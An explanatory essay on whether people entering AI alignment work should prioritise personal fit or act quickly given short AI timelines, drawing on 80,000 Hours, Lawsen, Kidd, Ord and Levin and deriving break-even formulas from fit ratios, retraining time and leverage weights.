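# Personal fit and AI timelines in choosing alignment work

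## The choice and the terms in which it is argued

Alignment work is research on making AI systems do what they should, along with policy, operations and communications work with the same aim. Much of the career advice for people who want to do it comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that studies which careers do the most good and has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016. Some advisers tell people to take the role that suits them best and not to worry about whether powerful AI arrives a few years sooner or later. Others think there may be so little time left that a useful job now is better than a better-suited job later.

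A graduate who writes unusually well about policy might expect to spend about six years in study and junior posts before her writing regularly reaches people who make decisions. She could instead spend one year learning machine-learning engineering (building, training and testing AI models) and try for a place on a safety team at an AI company. She codes adequately and would probably make a middling engineer, but she would start five years earlier.

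She is invented, but real people face much the same problem. A master's student in artificial intelligence at the University of Amsterdam described it in a forum question, *How should my timelines influence my career choice?* The student thought there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years. The student had planned to do a PhD of four or five years and then take a research post at a safety-minded organisation, but was now tempted by engineering because it seemed to need much less preparation. But the student enjoyed research more and suspected that other applicants would be stronger coders. The student thought the answer depended on personal fit for each job, on how valuable an extra engineer or researcher would be in the years just before human-level AI, and on how an engineer one year from now compares with a researcher in five or six. Those are nearly the right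 quantities, but they need sharper definitions.

### Time, fit and preparation

A timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level of capability. People often quote only the median, the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached that level. The median doesn't show how much of the probability falls in the next two or three years and how much after year six, which is what the graduate most needs to know. "Short" and "long" describe where most of the probability lies.

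The level of AI capability being forecast matters as much as the date. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress, but forecasters set different thresholds for it. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets a demanding one, requiring AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

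Automated AI R&D is a narrower milestone, the point at which AI systems can do AI research and development without human researchers. In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, the organisation's co-founder Benjamin Todd explained why so many people now watch for this milestone. He said each leading company could use existing chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers, about a thousand times the present workforce. These AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments, but Todd cited an estimate by the research organisation Forethought that five years of AI progress might still plausibly fit into one.

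The deadline that matters to someone choosing a job is the end of the window of influence, rather than either milestone. The window is the period in which a person's work can still change how advanced AI turns out. It may close before transformative AI arrives if governments have already settled the rules, or stay open for some time afterwards if people are still deciding how to use the systems. It may also differ by role. A policy writer's window might close when a law passes, and an engineer's when AI systems take over the engineering.

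80,000 Hours' career guide, *How to find the right career for you*, defines personal fit as how well someone expects to perform, if they work at it, compared with the typical person in the field. On this definition, a person's expected impact is the average impact of the role multiplied by their fit for it.

As a made-up example, suppose the typical engineer on a safety team does 12 units of good a year and the typical policy writer does 10. If the graduate would be half as productive as the typical engineer and twice as productive as the typical policy writer, she would produce 6 units a year in engineering and 20 in policy. Her fit ratio, *q*, is her yearly impact in the poorer-fitting role divided by her yearly impact in the better-fitting one, here 6/20 or 0.3. This ratio already includes engineering's higher average value, so she shouldn't count it again.

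Career capital is whatever raises a person's later impact. 80,000 Hours lists skills, connections, credentials, character and "runway", meaning savings to live on. The graduate would spend much of her six years building it. Retraining time, written *r*, is the number of years between deciding to change role and doing useful work in the new one. Her estimate of one year covers the learning, but if she then spends eight months looking for a job, *r* is nearer two.

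### Comparative advantage

Advisers also tell people to follow their comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task when they would give up less other useful work to do it than someone else would, so it isn't necessarily the task they're best at. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives an example with two people, Carlie and Dave, and two kinds of job. The figures are units of impact.

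| | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both, Carlie and Dave should both go there, for a total of 11. If there is only one useful post of each kind, putting Carlie in research and Dave in outreach gives 2 + 4 = 6, while putting Carlie in outreach and Dave in research gives 7 + 1 = 8. So Dave should do research, even though he is better at outreach than at research and Carlie is the better researcher. Moving him out of outreach loses 3 units, whereas moving Carlie loses 5.

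This works because the posts are whole jobs. If Carlie and Dave could divide their time freely, an economist would compare how much outreach each gives up per unit of research. Carlie gives up 3.5 units and Dave gives up 4, so Carlie would have the comparative advantage in research. 80,000 Hours instead uses the term for whichever job does the most good once people coordinate, which is the more natural reading when an organisation has one vacancy to fill. The result also depends on Dave cooperating. If he takes the outreach post regardless, Carlie adds nothing there and should do research.

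Hiring managers meet job candidates who mistake what they do best for their comparative advantage. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* (West, 2022) describes candidates who are the best in the world at optimising their company's obscure database and believe no organisation in the effective altruism movement needs that skill. They conclude that their comparative advantage is to stay where they are. West answers with an example from Gregory Mankiw's economics textbook, in which the basketball player LeBron James can mow a lawn faster than Kaitlyn can, but would give up $30,000 from a television commercial to do it, while she would give up $50. West adds that James should still film the commercial even if he is the best in the world at mowing lawns and earns no more from commercials than any other celebrity.

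The graduate is better at writing policy briefs than code, but she can't tell from that alone where her comparative advantage lies. She would also need to know who else might take each post and what they would do if they didn't get it.

### The case for putting fit first

The advice to put fit first rests on the claim that people doing the same kind of work differ more in what they achieve than one kind of work differs from another. Karnofsky (2021) built an approach on this claim in *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists*. (Longtermists give great weight to how the far future goes.) 80,000 Hours tended to describe paths to particular jobs, whereas Karnofsky described "aptitudes" that a person can build in many jobs and apply later. These include running organisations, working inside political institutions, research, communication, founding organisations, building communities,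 software engineering, information security and academia. Both of the graduate's options are on the list, since writing for policymakers counts as communication. Karnofsky thought a person could get a good sense of their progress as a communicator within two or three years.

When asked which aptitude does the most good, Karnofsky replied that the variance within aptitudes "probably mostly swamps" the variance between them. Someone struggling to keep a job that is high-impact in theory is likely to have less impact than someone succeeding in a different job. Building an aptitude until employers want it also takes a long time, and people stick at work they enjoy. This is the reasoning behind the rule of thumb "Do what you'll succeed at."

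Karnofsky offered this as an impression, without data. He accepted that some aptitudes do more good than others at the same level of success, but called any guess about which ones "pretty wild" and sensitive to the current state of the world, which could change quickly. Someone who thinks the world has since changed in a way that affects such guesses can accept most of the argument and still reach a different answer.

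80,000 Hours gives similar advice in its current career guide. It would never recommend a high-impact job that a person would be bad at, and it tells people who have several promising options, none clearly best, to pick the one that suits them most. It bases this on the multiplication above and adds that people who do well gain career capital and enjoy their work more.

Karnofsky later applied the idea directly to AI, writing that it is bad to rush into an AI-related job that is a mediocre fit, and better, if necessary, to stay out of AI-related jobs while building skills and waiting for a great fit. The piece's advice about working hours was "Jog, don't sprint." It also puts the chance of AI that can automate science and technology at more than 10% within about 15 years and better than even within the century, a forecast under which waiting a few years loses little.

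An AI safety researcher showed the same preference on a forum when asked whether "crunch time" had come. The researcher didn't think it had, and said that people starting out should follow some normal plan, such as getting into the best AI doctoral programme they could and learning to do research, because significantly better help in 5 or 10 years was worth more than not-very-good help now. The researcher expected some colleagues to disagree, but fewer than half.

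### The case for putting urgency first

Better help in ten years is worth more only if help can still make a difference then. Suppose automated AI R&D is two years away and the chance to influence the outcome ends when it arrives. The graduate's six-year path then contributes only what she writes in its first two years, while the middling engineer gets one full year on a safety team.

People don't have to be certain of a date like that to act on it. Todd set out the reasoning of those who favour urgency. They argue that if AI arrives soon, the world will be least prepared for it, so each person's work will have more effect. People should therefore plan for the early scenario, and if it doesn't happen they can turn to something else, probably without having closed off too many options. Some people who advise on AI policy careers went further in 2026. They expect a few critical moments in the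 next one to four years to account for most of what a person in the field will ever achieve, and they regard a six-year doctorate as close to indefensible.

These views have become more mainstream as forecast timelines have shortened. Todd cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gives a 60% chance of automated AI R&D by the end of 2028, and had heard similar expectations from staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The term "crunch time" is also back in use. Ajeya Cotra, who assesses AI risks at the evaluation organisation METR, uses it in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* for a potentially short window that may open within the next few years.

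The clearest institutional change came in 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its proactive effort on helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and it saw a window of opportunity before laws and norms were in place. It called the change a bet that might fail. The organisation still advised readers to consider fit. It suggested that those considering a similar move ask whether their actions matched their best-guess timelines, whether they should aim for results sooner, and which decisions made sense given their "personal situation and fit". It still did not think that everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI.

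A reader who replied to the announcement drew nearly the opposite lesson from short timelines. If transformative AI is five years off, the reader argued, people who have spent their careers reducing nuclear risks should be doing their most effective work right now. The same reasoning applies to other fields. Retraining takes time, and the less time there is, the larger the share of it a person spends as a beginner. Short timelines can therefore be a reason to stay in one's current field, at least for people whose skills are already useful.

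By 2026 Todd held a position between the two camps. A student who has just started college may not have graduated by 2029, and someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be 10 or 100 times better placed to help than a fresh graduate (a guess, though a large gap is plausible). Todd therefore advises most people to plan for a scenario somewhat later than the shortest one. In his view, younger people should lean towards medium-term scenarios, while established people, who have less career capital to gain, can concentrate on short ones.

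The graduate's choice may also be less stark than she thinks. Todd thinks it is very possible to get into operations, communications or policy roles in a couple of months, though he admits that many of the jobs are very competitive. Policy advisers report that some newcomers became leading experts on a narrow question within a year. If she could be writing useful briefs by next spring, short timelines are a reason to skip the further degree, but not to learn engineering. The choice is still hard if the path that suits her really does take six years.

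### What the answer depends on

In that hard case, the choice depends on four quantities. The first is the fit ratio, *q*. At *q* = 0.9 she loses little by becoming an engineer, while at *q* = 0.1 she would need ten years on a safety team to match one good year in policy. The second is retraining time, *r*, which has to include the chance that she never gets the job. The third is the time left before her window closes, which determines how many productive years each path contains. The fourth is the break-even timeline, the median arrival time at which the two paths have equal expected impact; *q* and *r* together determine it.

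The fourth is leverage, which Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be true. Leverage is separate from probability. If the graduate thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that AI arrives within three years, but that a year's work would count four times as much in that case as it would if AI arrived later, she should give that scenario as much weight as all the later ones combined.

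## How short timelines must be before the better-suited role loses

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Alex Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, calculated how a six-year delay would change the value of someone's career. Lawsen took the odds from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. Forecasters there gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by July 2027, a 41% chance of arriving after January 2029 (then about six years away), and a 9% chance of having already arrived under the question's definition.

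If work done after AGI is worth nothing, someone who starts at once can do some good in 91% of cases, compared with only 41% for someone who starts six years later, after a PhD. The delayed career therefore has 45% (41/91) of the value of the immediate one. The PhD would have to multiply the person's impact by about 2.2 to make up for the delay.

Lawsen mainly wanted to stop people from treating a median forecast as the date AGI will arrive. The same forecasters gave only a 7% chance of AGI arriving in 2027 itself. They gave a 25% chance that it would arrive before August 2024 and an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050. A student who heard "2027" and gave up on a PhD ending in 2029 would have been ignoring a two-in-five chance that AGI would arrive after they finished.

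Lawsen didn't want readers to take these figures literally either, because nobody can forecast this sort of thing reliably. Extra uncertainty should flatten the distribution, which moves some probability to later dates, when a PhD would have been worthwhile, but may also move some to very early dates, when it wouldn't.

The 45% is probably too low even on the Metaculus figures, because it compares the chances of starting in time and ignores how many useful years follow. The forecasts implied that if AGI hadn't arrived by January 2029, there was about a one-in-four chance it wouldn't arrive before 2050 either, so a late starter who began before AGI could expect a fairly large number of useful years. If we draw a smooth curve through the figures and count useful years up to 2050, the late starter gets about 57% as many as the early one. On that count, the PhD needs to multiply impact by about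 1.8.

### What a PhD student does for six years

Lawsen called it badly wrong to treat a PhD as six years of learning with no output. A PhD is closer to a junior research job, although students on American programmes often spend the first year or two taking classes. Collin Burns, for example, was in the second year of his PhD when he produced a paper that Lawsen thought should count for something.

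Some careers require a PhD, so a person who skips it takes a different path and often spends the first couple of years learning the basics. Skipping the degree therefore doesn't bring the same career forward by six years. Either path may be much more valuable than the other for reasons unrelated to timelines.

Some of Lawsen's points count against doing a PhD. If AGI comes soon, it will probably come from scaling up something like current methods, and people in industry can work on the largest models more easily than academics. A student may not be able to work on anything relevant to alignment. Many jobs don't need a PhD, so it is a mistake to begin one without checking whether an employer would hire you now. Lawsen still concluded that a person's fit for a particular PhD matters much more than the timeline, and suspected that fit matters more for this decision than for most others.

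Tristan Cook, replying to the post, agreed about fit and medians but didn't think Lawsen had shown that the decision barely depends on timelines. Most timeline estimates had shortened in the previous few years, so Cook thought fewer people should probably be doing PhDs now. Cook suggested thinking of this as a higher "personal fit bar", meaning that a person would need to be better suited to a PhD than before to justify starting one.

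Lawsen replied that they disagreed somewhat about how far the ideal number had moved, and more about whether anyone should plan careers by first deciding what share of a community should do each kind of work. But an individual can use Cook's bar without a central plan, and then has to decide how high to set it for a given timeline.

### Comparing plans across several dates

Ryan Kidd, who helps run a training programme for alignment researchers, had noticed many newcomers adopting short timelines and dropping everything for research that might pay off quickly. Kidd thought many of them didn't yet have the skills to make much difference in a short-timeline world. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, Kidd set out an exercise for them. ("Argmax" means the option that gives the largest value.)

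The person writes down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042. For each date, they write the plan they would follow if they were certain AGI would arrive then, and estimate how much that plan would lower the chance of catastrophe. They multiply each plan's estimated impact by the probability of its date and work towards the plan with the highest score.

The last step can pick the wrong plan because it scores each plan only in the scenario the person wrote it for. In the invented example below, someone has three plans, and the three dates have probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%.

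| Plan | Impact if 2027 | Impact if 2032 | Impact if 2042 | Score in its own scenario | Expected impact across all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take an engineering job now | 10 | 8 | 8 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Train for two years first | 0 | 12 | 14 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Do a long doctorate | 0 | 0 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Kidd's exercise favours the doctorate, which has the lowest expected impact of the three. Kidd suggested blending the plans, but mainly for risk-averse people. Someone who cares only about expected impact should also prefer a plan that does reasonably well across several dates. One commenter proposed a similar approach, in which a person would choose a policy for the years to 2027, revise it if AGI hadn't arrived, and estimate the value of the whole sequence.

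Other commenters questioned the inputs. One had most of their probability within five years and thought 2024, 2026 and 2028 would be better dates. Kidd replied that people were free to choose their own dates, which anyone doing the exercise today will need to do because 2027 is only weeks away. Another thought people overestimate how long it takes to become useful, since a few had contributed within a year, though they generally had a background in machine learning. A third had met many aspiring researchers who chose a PhD because they expected to have no impact if AI came soon. These researchers had hardly considered governance or outreach, where they might have been useful sooner.

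Another objection to Kidd's exercise is that if you plan as though you were sure of a date, you see no value in learning more about the date, or about how good you'd be in scenarios you have ruled out. Revisiting the plan regularly, as Kidd recommends, doesn't help much if the plan produces no new evidence. For someone who has never done research, an internship might be worth more than its direct output because of the evidence it provides.

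### Two more published estimates

A first-year university student published a similar calculation in 2026, comparing a sprint into technical alignment research with staying at university to build deeper foundations. In the student's made-up figures, the sprint is worth 5 units if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium. The slower path is worth nothing if timelines are short and 50 if they are medium. If short and medium timelines are equally likely, the sprint has an expected value of 3.5 and the slower path 25. The sprint wins only if the student is at least 91% confident that timelines are short, and the student thought it should be worrying to be that confident about something so uncertain.

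The 91% depends almost entirely on the 50. If *p* is the probability of short timelines, the two options are equal when 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 50(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 48/53. The break-even falls to 78% if the 50 is replaced with 20, to 62% with 10, and to 50% with 7. The student said that the numbers were invented and that readers should use their own. Someone who does unusually well could have 25 times the sprint's impact, but a first-year student has little evidence that they'll do that well.

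The philosopher Toby Ord made a simpler estimate about whether to write another book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including planning, writing, publication and a year or more for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI by then at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had if AI weren't a concern. Ord once thought there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

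Ord's delay is only a year shorter than Lawsen's, so most of the difference between 80% and 45% comes from the forecasts. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The Metaculus forecasters answered a different question much earlier. Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

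### A general rule

Any rule for choosing between two starting dates must assume something about how the chance of being too late grows over time. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), Adam Gleave reasoned that with a ten-year timeframe, a person could finish a PhD and still have around five years to contribute. A reader objected that AI arriving *within* ten years is different from AI arriving *in about* ten years, because if ten years is only the median estimate, AI could come next year. The reader concluded that people in this position should start research as soon as possible.

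Another reader replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every future. A PhD that tripled the quality of someone's research could easily be worth doing even if it halved the time they had left for research.

The exchange suggests treating the window of influence like a radioactive atom with a half-life. The rules below are arithmetic based on that idea and don't come from any of these authors. Suppose an open window closes at a constant rate λ per year, whatever has happened so far. The chance that it is still open after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*), and the median closing time is ln 2/λ, or 0.693/λ. If the median is five years, λ is 0.139, and an open window has about a 13% chance of closing in any given year.

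Take the graduate choosing between policy writing and engineering. Count her yearly impact in policy, the better-suited role, as 1 unit. It begins after *D* years. Engineering is worth *q* units a year and begins after *r* years. Adding up the expected impact of every future year gives:

- e^(−λ*D*)/λ for policy
- *q* × e^(−λ*r*)/λ for engineering

The λ underneath is the same in both, so engineering wins if *q* > e^(−λ(*D* − *r*)). The two paths are equal when the median is

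(*D* − *r*) × ln 2 / ln(1/*q*).

She should take the poorer-fitting role if the window's median is shorter than the break-even median, and wait for the better one if it is longer. The table gives the break-even median for two lengths of extra wait, *D* − *r*.

| Fit ratio *q* | Better role starts 2 years later | Better role starts 5 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.2 years | 32.9 years |
| 0.8 | 6.2 years | 15.5 years |
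| 0.5 | 2.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 0.3 | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.25 | 1.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.1 | 0.6 years | 1.5 years |

The graduate needs six years for policy and one for engineering, so the right-hand column applies. With her *q* of 0.3, she should choose engineering only if she thinks the window is more likely than not to close within 2.9 years. If she were 80% as productive in engineering as in policy, she should choose it at any median under 15.5 years. In the row for 0.5, where fit doubles what a person achieves, the break-even median equals the extra wait.

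The formula also gives Cook's bar, which is how many times more impact a person must have in the better role to justify waiting for it. For a five-year wait, the bar is 2^(5/*M*), where *M* is the median timeline in years. When the median falls from 25 years to 20, the bar rises from 1.15 to 1.19, a difference hardly anyone could detect in their own case. When the median falls from 5 years to 2.5, the bar rises from 2 to 4.

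So Lawsen's title is about right for people with long timelines but wrong for people with very short ones. Benjamin Todd made much the same point in reply to Lawsen, saying that a change in someone's median timeline from 25 years to 20 wouldn't matter much, but that how much they should invest in career capital could depend heavily on how likely they think AI is within ten years.

The same method settles the half-life exchange about PhDs, at least on its own figures. With a median of ten years, a five-year delay leaves 71% of a career's value. If the PhD tripled the quality of the research, the person would achieve about 2.1 times as much by doing it as by starting research at once. The first reader was right that AI might arrive during the PhD, but that doesn't mean the person should skip it.

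### When the better-suited job is available now

Many people already have a job that suits them and are deciding whether to leave it. For them, short timelines have the opposite effect and favor staying in the better-suited role.

Suppose a policy analyst has been doing useful work for years. A safety team's work seems more urgent to her, and she thinks she would do *v* times as much good there per year, even allowing for her weaker fit. (Here *v* is the fit ratio, now greater than 1 because the work is so much more valuable.) She would first have to retrain for *r* years, producing nothing useful during that time. Staying is worth 1/λ and switching is worth *v* × e^(−λ*r*)/λ, so switching is better only if the window's median is longer than *r* × ln 2/ln *v*.

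| Value of the new role, *v* | Six months' retraining | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |
| 1.5 times | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 times | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 times | 0.3 years | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |

If the analyst needs a year to retrain for a role worth 1.2 times her present one, she should stay where she is unless her median estimate of how long the window will stay open is at least 3.8 years. If the new role is worth twice as much as her present one, a median of one year is enough.

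Retraining takes up the years when the window is most likely to be open, and the benefit comes later. In an extreme case with a median of six months, the window has only a one-in-four chance of still being open after a year of retraining, so even a role worth twice as much gives her half the expected impact of staying. People who think AI is nearly here and drop useful work to learn something more urgent may be making this mistake. The reader who wanted nuclear-risk specialists to do their most effective work now rather than retrain made a similar argument.

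She may also fail to get the new job. Suppose she has a probability *s* of getting it and can return to her old work if she doesn't. The effective value of the new role is then 1 + *s*(*v* − 1). If the new job is worth twice as much as her old one but she has a one-in-five chance of getting it, its effective value is only 1.2 times that of her old job, and her break-even median rises from 1 year to 3.8 years.

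In both cases short timelines favour the job in which the person would be useful sooner. For the graduate that is engineering, and for the analyst it is her current job, even though she thinks the other one is more urgent. Under this rule, a person who could start either job next month doesn't need a forecast to choose between them and would take the one in which they would do more good per year.

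### A known deadline or an uncertain one

The constant rate is a convenient assumption that strongly affects the results. Suppose the graduate knew that the window would close in exactly *T* years. She would compare *T* − 6 years of policy work with *q* × (*T* − 1) years of engineering. At *q* = 0.5, these are equal when *T* is 11 years, whereas under the constant rate the two options are equal at a median of 5 years.

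The difference comes from the later years. If the window has the same chance of closing each year and a median of five years, there is a one-in-four chance that it stays open for more than ten years and a one-in-eight chance that it stays open for more than fifteen. Most of the better-suited path's value comes from those cases. So the graduate should become an engineer if she expects the window to close in ten years, give or take a few months, but write policy if ten years is just the middle of a very wide range.

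An example by a writer on AI policy careers shows how this affects a real choice. Someone can spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which will make them 40% more effective in each later year, or start work at once. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, they get either seven years of ordinary work or five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is an exact tie. The writer then replaced the single date with a spread of dates, and the degree came out slightly ahead. (The writer went on to give extra weight to the earliest years, which reversed the result, but that is a question about leverage.)

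Forecasters who publish full distributions usually put a lot of probability on late dates. Ord gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. If the chance of arrival were the same each year, his median of 12 years would imply a range of roughly 2 to 40 years. For someone with views like Ord's, the break-even medians in the first table may therefore favor the poorer-fitting role somewhat too much. The correction is limited, though, because people retire, so extra time beyond the first few decades isn't much use to them.

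### Useful work during the preparation

The first table also assumes that the graduate has no impact during her six years of preparation, whereas Lawsen expects PhD students to produce research. Suppose she has 20% of her eventual policy impact while studying and working in junior posts, but still produces nothing during the year she spends learning engineering. At *q* = 0.5, the break-even median falls from 5 years to 2.9. Engineering also loses if the median is below about nine months, because she would probably still be retraining when the window closed.

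At her own *q* of 0.3, that 20% is enough to make policy the better choice at every median. Anyone who is at least as productive while preparing for the better-suited role as they would be once established in the other also has no reason to switch, however short their timelines are. This condition is hard to meet for a student who spends two years in classes, but not for a junior policy analyst whose manager sends her briefs to legislators.

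Work during training matters less if it isn't relevant to alignment. A PhD student who publishes regularly on an unrelated subject gains skill, but the papers don't count as output in this calculation.

### Skills that keep growing

The formulas assume that a person reaches full productivity on a particular day and stays there, which isn't true of many careers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd said that a person's ability to help rises over time while the leverage of their work falls, and that the best year for impact is when the two curves cross.

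The picture of two crossing curves is helpful, but the point where they cross depends on the units used to draw them. Expected impact is highest in the year when ability multiplied by leverage and by the chance of an open window peaks. Before that year, ability grows by a larger percentage than leverage and the chance of an open window together shrink.

Todd guesses that ten years in government might make someone 10 times better placed to help, which implies growth of about 26% a year. Leaving leverage aside, the risk of being too late would cancel out that growth if the median time left to help were three years. If the median is longer, each further year of seniority during the decade adds more to her expected impact than that risk takes away. If the ten years made her 100 times better placed, the two would cancel at a median of only a year and a half. Few people can expect gains like these,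 least of all those who already hold senior posts.

### Changing course later

Both rules treat the choice as final, but in practice people leave jobs and degrees. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out to people put off by the length of a PhD that they can leave for somewhere more influential if they come to believe that timelines are short. The post warns that leaving may upset the student's supervisor, which could also be bad for the safety community.

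A long path is less risky than it looks in the tables because she can leave it early. If the graduate begins her policy studies and sees clear signs after two years that AI is moving faster than she thought, she can still spend a year learning engineering. She'll have lost two years but kept whatever she learned.

But the option works only if the warning comes early enough. Lawsen pointed out that someone who learns that timelines are short only when AGI arrives can't act on it, whereas someone who learns that they are long can still change plans. This is a reason to lean towards acting as if timelines are short. Lawsen also thought it easier to drop out of a PhD than into one, which favours acting as if timelines are long, and wasn't sure which effect was larger.

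A commenter on Kidd's post tried to calculate how long to keep exploring before committing. A well-known rule for choosing from a series of options is to spend about 37% of the available time looking, then take the next option that beats all the earlier ones. With a median timeline of 15 years, the commenter should explore for five or six years. But if the exploring had begun with an earlier job in software engineering, there were only about three years of exploring left, and if it had begun with a computer science degree, there was less than one. The rule isn't much help here, because the answer depends on when the exploring began and the rule assumes that people know how much time they have.

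### Work after AI arrives

Lawsen's calculation assumes that all work is worthless from the day AGI arrives. Lawsen didn't believe this, and said it was especially unlikely under Metaculus's AGI definitions, which an AI system might meet well before it changed the world.

In *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (2023), Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the alignment research organisation Redwood Research, instead planned personally for four more years of "midgame", in which AI was a mainstream interest but AGI wasn't imminent. A three-year "endgame" would follow, in which companies knew they were building transformative systems. The four years were shorter than Shlegeris's median estimate.

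Shlegeris had assumed that most of the value of this work would come in the midgame, but became less sure on reflection. By the endgame it might be too late to invent new alignment techniques, but a company might badly need someone who had spent four years on one relevant problem, such as how to choose which 0.1% of an AI system's decisions a person should check. Someone who knew a research topic well might also be good at directing AI systems working on it, so years spent becoming an expert could still be useful after AI had begun to do much of the research.

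A fixed extension like this changes the graduate's answer only slightly. Suppose the window stays open for three years after AI reaches the milestone she's watching, and the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. At *q* = 0.5, her break-even median for the milestone falls from 5 years to about 4.75. The change is small because the three extra years would help her engineering career as well as her policy career.

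It makes much more difference if some of the value lasts. If she works for 30 years and her work after the window closes keeps 5% of its earlier value, then at *q* = 0.5 engineering wins only if the median is between about 1.4 and 3.7 years. If later work keeps 20% of its value, engineering doesn't win at any median, because she would have decades to benefit from being twice as good at policy. This assumes that people keep doing work that matters for decades after AI can do most of it. Someone who expects that can choose mainly by fit, but the first table still applies for anyone who expects human work to stop mattering within months.

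## Whether work counts for more if AI arrives soon

A break-even median assumes that a year of alignment work is equally useful whether AI arrives in 2028 or in 2040. People who favour urgency think a year's work counts for more if AI comes soon, so they would weight early scenarios by more than their probability. Even modest extra weight can reverse a career decision.

### A master's degree, weighted three ways

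Trevor Levin compares taking a master's in public policy with going straight to work in *Timelines to what?* (2026), from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work. He assumes that the student gives up work in 2027 and 2028, is 40% more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036, and gets no benefit after that, because by then the rest of their CV will matter more. Under these assumptions, the two options tie exactly if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033.

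Levin objects to treating the arrival of transformative AI as a deadline. People will probably make the most important decisions in the years before and after it, and have probably made some already. He would rather forecast when people will make those decisions than when AI will reach some level of capability.

Those two forecasts can be quite far apart. Levin mostly defers on capabilities to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, whose views imply about a 25% chance of fully automated AI R&D by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. But Greenblatt put only about 15% of the importance of the decisions before 2029 and 40% after 2036. If importance is spread evenly within each period, half of it comes after 2034, nearly four years later than his median for automation.

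| Period | Greenblatt's share of decision importance | Levin's leverage weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

With Greenblatt's shares, taking the degree comes out ahead, at 103 points of importance compared with 100 for starting work in January 2027. Someone who takes the degree gets none of the first 15 points, 1.4 times the next 45, and the remaining 40 unchanged.

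Levin then asked in which scenarios a person's work would change the outcome most. He gave a weight of 3 to scenarios in which AI arrives before 2029, 1 to those from 2029 to 2036, and one-third to those after 2036. With these weights, the person who starts at once still gets 100 points, but the one who takes the degree gets only 74. Levin therefore favoured starting immediately, even with less training.

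He is on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree and says he probably won't go back. But he says the weights are quite possibly "totally wrong". He adapted them crudely from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey by Coefficient Giving.

### How much the answer depends on the weights

Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a break-even point for the degree, but we can calculate it from the figures. Let *w* be the weight on the period before 2029, where the next eight years have a weight of 1. The student loses 15*w* points by missing 2027 and 2028, and the years that the degree improves would be worth 45 points without it. The degree breaks even if it multiplies yearly impact by 1 + 15*w*/45, or 1 + *w*/3.

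To break even, the degree has to multiply impact by about 1.33 with no leverage weights, or by 2 with a weight of 3. A degree that adds 40% breaks even at *w* = 1.2, so it would still lose if Levin had overstated the weight by a factor of two. Someone who thinks work is only 10% more useful in the earliest scenarios should take that degree.

The weight on the years after 2036 makes no difference, because Levin assumed that the degree has no effect by then. If the 40% gain were permanent and those later years counted as much as the ones before them, the degree would lose only if *w* were above 2.3. The result also depends on how much useful work the student does during the two years of study. At Levin's weight of 3, the degree ties with the job if the student does 60% as much useful work while studying as they would have done in the job.

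Levin's method is also rough in a way that is harder to correct. He chose the weights for scenarios in which AI arrives before 2029 or after 2036, but applied them to importance spread over calendar years. Work done in 2027 may still affect a decision made in 2034. The method doesn't count that effect, so it probably makes the early start look a little worse than it is.

Falling leverage affects the graduate's choice between six years of preparation for policy and one year of retraining for engineering in the same way as a higher chance of being too late. If leverage falls at a steady rate *g*, this adds *g* to λ, the rate at which her window closes, and engineering is the better choice if *q* > e^(−(λ + *g*)(*D* − *r*)). The comparison is the same whether leverage depends on the year she works or the year AI arrives.

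If leverage is constant, engineering is the better choice at her *q* of 0.3 only if the median is below 2.9 years. If leverage falls by 10% a year, the break-even median rises to 5.1 years. At 20% a year, about the rate Levin's weights imply, it is nearly 40 years, so she could be quite sure that the window will stay open for decades and still do better to become a middling engineer now.

### Where a better estimate might come from

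Much therefore depends on how fast leverage falls, and little evidence supports the weight of 3. Neglectedness is the easiest part of the argument to quantify. If timelines are long, Greenblatt expects many more people, including world leaders, to take notice, and existing work to have had more time to produce results. Each extra person would then matter less.

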